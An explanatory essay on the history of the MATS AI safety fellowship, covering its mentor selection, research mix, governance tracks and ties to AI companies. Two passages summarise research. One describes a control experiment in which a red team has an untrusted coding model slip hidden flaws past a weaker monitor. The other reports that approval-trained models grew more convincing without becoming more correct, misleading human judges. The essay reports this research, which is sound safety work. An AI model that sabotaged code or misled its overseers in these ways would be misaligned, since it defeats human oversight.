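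Someone then asked what the shares would be without Goodharting, since a third and a fifth did not seem very high. The answer was perhaps half as much or less, especially for evaluations. Halving both would have reduced their combined share from 53 percent to about 27. Finally, MATS said it had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor, though it accepted that its outreach might need improvement.

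Some of these reasons are stronger than others. MATS was a prosaic program, and most of its work had been prosaic since Hubinger's trial. But much of that early work was speculative theory with slow feedback, so a program could be entirely prosaic and still neglect the kind of research the reader wanted to protect.

The argument about touching reality is better, and the winter cohort produced a good example of it. Interpretability researchers had published "circuits", accounts of which parts of a small language model perform a particular task. Niels uit de Bos, a scholar, and Garriga-Alonso tested three of them on the inputs where the circuit's behavior differed most from the full model's. Two of the three failed badly, even on ordinary examples of the task they were supposed to explain. An error in a theory of agents, by contrast, might go unnoticed for years. The example also partly supports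 the critic, because these circuits had looked like clear, finished results until someone examined the worst cases. Quick feedback helps researchers correct mistakes, but it does not show that they are working on the most important problem. Kidd did not estimate the expected value of either kind of work.

Scholars were also under some pressure to produce legible results, whatever MATS intended. At the end of the summer, 75 percent of scholars said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. Fewer winter scholars named this obstacle at the end of the program than at the start, and MATS took this as a sign that they had chosen publishable projects more deliberately. Choosing projects this way is sensible for someone who needs a job, but it favors work that can become a conference paper within months. However, MATS said that it cared more about scholars' later careers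 than about their output during the program, and that some mentors told scholars to change projects often to develop their judgment.

Kidd's examples do count as exploration, but most were close to the mainstream. Cyborgism, simulator theory and activation engineering all dealt with existing neural networks. Of his five examples, only agent foundations was plainly meant to apply to AI built in some other way. Activation engineering best shows the value of exploration, since it grew partly out of the maze experiments in Turner's stream and other researchers went on to use it. By the winter Janus, Dupuis, Wentworth and Hebbar had all left. New theorists partly replaced them, so exploration continued, but few of the speculative agendas kept the same mentors for long.

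Kidd said that MATS largely agreed with its funders' priorities, and there is no sign that a donor vetoed a research agenda. But MATS also acknowledged that the number of scholars it could afford depended partly on how much funders liked that cohort's mentors. Choosing a mentor whom funders disliked could therefore reduce the number of places in other streams. If MATS wanted new donors so that it could back more speculative research, its leaders would have liked the summer's mix to be more speculative than it was.

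MATS accepted 15 mentors that summer and refused about two, which is good evidence that it was not refusing theorists in large numbers. The selection questions can therefore have excluded very few people, though these figures omit researchers who never heard about the call or stayed away because they expected a poor reception. The mix of research depended far more on who volunteered and on how many scholars each mentor received, which MATS decided. After the winter, its leaders decided that interpretability had become too large, and in May 2024 they planned to move places toward oversight and control, which is also mostly experimental work.

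## Governance, oversight and security join the program, 2024–2026

In May 2024 MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented" in its winter cohort. Later cohorts would have fewer mentors in that subject and more in evaluations, oversight and control, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024). MATS also planned to recruit governance mentors and set up an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors from the applicants.

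### A smaller share for interpretability

MATS set targets for summer 2024. This table compares them with the division of scholars in the winters before and after.

| Subject | Winter 2023–24 | Target, summer 2024 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Agent foundations (from 2024–25, "agency") | 8% | not given | 13% |
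| Governance | not given | not given | 10% |

The figures for the earlier winter are based on each scholar's own research, and those for the later winter on the mentor's track, so small differences between them mean little. "Agency" includes cooperation between AI systems, ways for an AI to learn human values, and shard theory, as well as agent foundations.

The summer targets lowered interpretability's share of scholars but not their number, because the program grew from 63 scholars to about 90. A 35 percent share meant about 32 people in interpretability, compared with 28 in the winter. Oversight and control would grow much faster, from about 11 scholars to 24. One reader noticed how many interpretability mentors were still on the summer list, and a mentor counted 11 out of 39 in mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 out of 23 before. MATS replied that the subject still attracted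 the most interest from applicants and prospective mentors. The number of scholars with interpretability mentors fell the following winter, to 18 out of 77.

In a comment on MATS's retrospective, Kidd called control "a vital and growing component of my strategy portfolio" and said it had strong support among leading researchers in prosaic alignment.

One control project that MATS lists among the results of summer 2024 dealt with a model that does harm in many small steps, none of which is catastrophic or proves bad intent. The researchers had an untrusted model write code while a weaker, well-tested model monitored each task. A second layer of software used the untrusted model's past actions to update an estimate of whether it was aligned, and chose stricter or looser monitoring accordingly. A red team then tested the setup by using the untrusted model to insert hidden flaws into the code.

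Another paper on the list illustrates the need for better oversight. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about a text and by 18.3 percent on programming problems.

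### Choosing mentors with outside advisors

The advisory board was a panel that rated prospective mentors for winter 2024–25. *MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that MATS listed about 100 candidates for the panel and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each advisor scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own field, and could recommend how many scholars each applicant should have. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly to offset the panel's biases.

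In summer 2023 MATS had turned down only about two mentors, but for winter 2024–25, 87 people applied and asked for 223 scholars in total, when MATS expected to have 80 places. It accepted fewer than half of them, and at very different rates, as figures from MATS show:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
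| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

If interpretability applicants had been accepted at the overall rate of 44 percent, the track would have had ten or eleven mentors instead of seven. Interpretability had more applicants than any other track, so the cut was a choice by MATS and its advisors. Hostility to interpretability among the advisors is an unlikely explanation, because six of the 12 worked on it, as many as worked on control. MATS did not publish average scores by track, so it is unclear whether interpretability applicants scored lower or lost places to the preference for variety.

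Governance mentors had 1.3 scholars each on average, the fewest of any track, while interpretability mentors had the most, at 2.6. Governance therefore had 16 percent of the mentors but only 10 percent of the scholars.

MATS at first kept the advisors' names secret, hoping for franker ratings, and compared this to anonymous peer review. A reader objected that outsiders could check almost nothing from a count of advisors by field. The reader added that anonymous review was a recent invention in science without a great record, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named. MATS later published 10 of the 12 names. Several, including Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, had been MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating an advisor gave themselves.

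Only one of the 12 worked on agent foundations. For summer 2025, MATS added five advisors, including Clifton and Oesterheld, who work on cooperation, and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Why governance came late

MATS had been looking for governance mentors for more than a year before it announced the change. In winter 2022–23 it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but both declined to take scholars beyond the online training. For summer 2023 it approached seven researchers in governance and strategy, and one was interested. It tried again the following winter with little success. Before summer 2024 it wrote to 25 people, asked them to tell their colleagues, and received seven expressions of interest. Four governance mentors joined that summer, or six counting two who worked mainly on value alignment.

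Kidd gave two explanations for the shortage. Other fellowships, including those at the research organization RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were already using most of the available mentors. Some governance researchers may also have avoided MATS because of its ties to alignment research and to Berkeley's longtermist and rationalist communities. People who advise governments might not want that association, and MATS was considering how to support them without it.

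Kidd also argued that MATS had long helped policymakers indirectly. Owain Evans, Beth Barnes and Francis Rhys Ward had worked on testing what models can do, and Jeffrey Ladish on demonstrating dangerous capabilities. The argument is reasonable because regulators need such tests, but designing them doesn't teach people to write or enforce rules.

The shortage of mentors explains the small number of governance places up to summer 2024 better than it explains the number in later cohorts. By winter 2024–25, 15 people had applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six.

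### Supplying the AI companies

Akash, a reader who worked in AI policy, made the sharpest objection to the mix. MATS had asked scholars which organizations they wanted at its career fair, and the 23 respondents named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI most often. Akash suspected that most scholars would do more good at the British or American AI Safety Institute, at METR or in new organizations. The companies could already attract and pay excellent people, while governments had more trouble. Akash wanted MATS to move much closer to the balance at ERA, another fellowship, where two thirds of the fellows would work on governance or technical governance. Otherwise, Akash suggested, MATS was in effect "an upskilling program for the scaling labs", meaning the companies that build the largest models.

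Kidd replied that most scholars worked on subjects in which the companies had some of the world's best teams. The scholars also liked the government institutes and evaluation organizations, but wanted to continue their own research. More people in the field also believed that the most useful alignment research would happen inside the companies, or among outside auditors with special access to their models. Founding an organization was hard because money was scarce. Kidd added that the survey was about whom to invite to a fair, so it was little evidence of whether scholars wanted to start something of their own.

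Nanda, who acknowledged an obvious bias as a Google DeepMind employee, made a similar case. Nanda argued that some research needs direct access to the newest models, that new researchers learn engineering faster among skilled colleagues, and that whoever builds human-level AI should have an excellent alignment team. Nanda was also skeptical of inexperienced people founding organizations. Mentors' assessments of 56 scholars support that skepticism. The mentors thought 23 could get an offer from a company's safety team within a year, but only nine could found a research organization.

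Akash accepted much of this but answered that scholars' interests depend on the program, because MATS picks the mentors and mentors pick people who want to do their kind of research. He is right, and this weakens Kidd's first explanation, because if 44 percent of places go to interpretability, many scholars will want to join Anthropic's interpretability team. It doesn't settle whether such a job is a good outcome. Kidd thought it was, because MATS gave companies a stronger pool of applicants and let senior researchers observe a possible colleague for up to six and a half months. He expected this to produce more hires in total, but offered no evidence that the companies would otherwise have left the posts empty.

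The two were closer on governance than they first seemed. Kidd said that the limit was mentors rather than money, and that MATS would try to support many of ERA's mentors if ERA disappeared.

Kidd then acknowledged that money and status might attract some scholars to the companies, but pointed to mentors' ratings of how committed scholars were to reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85 percent of scholars scored at least 6. A 5 described someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. Another reader objected that many of the mentors worked at or closely with the companies, and so had made the same choice themselves.

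Kidd then reported that 63 percent of the scholars who scored 5 or lower had a mentor at one of the companies, compared with 27 percent of the rest. Company mentors gave an average score of 7.3, and other mentors gave 8.0. Kidd thought the company mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to have less committed scholars. The critic found the second explanation much more likely.

The data do not show which is right. In a cohort of 63, the percentages imply that only about eight scholars scored 5 or lower, five of them with company mentors. The ratings also predate these scholars' jobs, and Kidd himself worried that good intentions might fade inside a company or that staff might find it hard to raise an alarm. Because of these concerns, MATS planned a workshop on safety culture in the companies. In its alumni survey, 3.7 percent said they worked on making AI more capable.

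### Larger cohorts and a new name

MATS had 98 scholars in summer 2025 and 57 mentors chosen from 115 candidates, according to its page on the cohort. For summer 2026, it planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors. The number of mentors per scholar had risen sharply, partly because large groups now supervise together.

The biggest of these is the "megastream", whose mentors come from Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere. Anthropic opens it with a session where dozens of researchers propose projects, and scholars have about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. MATS says that people in this stream often go on to work long-term at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. This is close to the arrangement that Akash criticized and Kidd defended, though the British government's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also has streams.

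By 2026 the program had its present name, Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, which kept the initials but dropped "theory" and "scholars". The name does not include governance, although MATS listed it alongside alignment, interpretability and security when it invited applications for summer 2026.

For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* offers seven tracks. Many streams belong to more than one, and there are 56 different streams in all:

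| Track | Streams |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 |
| Policy and governance | 11 |
| Biosecurity | 9 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 |
| Systems security | 4 |

Governance has grown since 2024, when it had four mentors. Its track covers regulation and institutions as well as the technical systems needed to enforce rules. The systems security track is about protecting the computers that run advanced AI, for example by preventing theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. One stream, led by Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman, is in both tracks. The two subjects overlap because governments cannot enforce limits on computing without some way to check the hardware.

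The biosecurity track includes pathogen detection and medical countermeasures, but it is still close to the program's other research. Seven of its nine streams are also in the empirical track, where researchers run machine learning experiments.

The empirical track now combines interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations, so the list no longer gives each area's share. The boundaries between these areas had also blurred. Nanda's summer 2026 stream, for example, allowed scholars to study a model's internals or read its written reasoning, whichever worked better.

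### What remains of agent foundations

Agent foundations remains a small part of the program. About five scholars worked on it in winter 2023–24. Ten scholars were categorized under "agency" the following winter, but it is unknown how many of them worked on agent foundations. Abram Demski offered a stream for summer 2026 on when people can justifiably trust an AI. Demski described applicants' suitability as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, though someone excellent at only one could still be an acceptable fit.

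Demski is not on the winter 2027 list. Four of the six theory streams on it are also in the empirical track. The other two belong to Ngo and to ARC, which is looking for a systematic mathematical way to explain how neural networks behave. ARC's work is highly theoretical but concerns the kind of AI people already build. MATS therefore still includes theory, but the share of it that would apply to every kind of AI has become very small.

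MIRI, long the center of agent foundations, also contributed to this decline when it turned toward technical governance in 2024. Kidd had wanted the research of Hebbar and four others at MIRI to continue, but was also excited about the new direction. Two MATS alumni had moved from the old research to the new: Peter Barnett, who was one of the five, and Lisa Thiergart, who now mentors in the systems security track. As MIRI's agent foundations program shrank, there were fewer senior people to supervise such research and fewer jobs for anyone MATS trained in it.

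### Interpretability and fellowships elsewhere

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures its progress on them by experiment. MATS had decided to reduce interpretability's share of its program about a year and a half earlier.

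Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, an advisor for winter 2024–25, went further in May 2026. Replying to Braun (2026) in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Shlegeris judged that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety because its researchers could have done other work. Dan Braun had praised people who take on ambitious projects, even when the projects fail, and complained that jobs and funding discourage them. Shlegeris did not oppose ambition as such and was glad that ARC had tried its approach. But it is hard to know what interpretability researchers would have achieved elsewhere, and Shlegeris works on control, which competes for the same researchers.

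Other fellowships widened their research too. SPAR, a part-time remote program, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and included biosecurity for the first time. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects and streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly and labeled each by research theme. Garg regards every project as a bet by a senior researcher and wanted to see where the field was betting. Labeling projects this way makes very different programs comparable, but it measures what mentors offer, which can differ greatly from what participants do.
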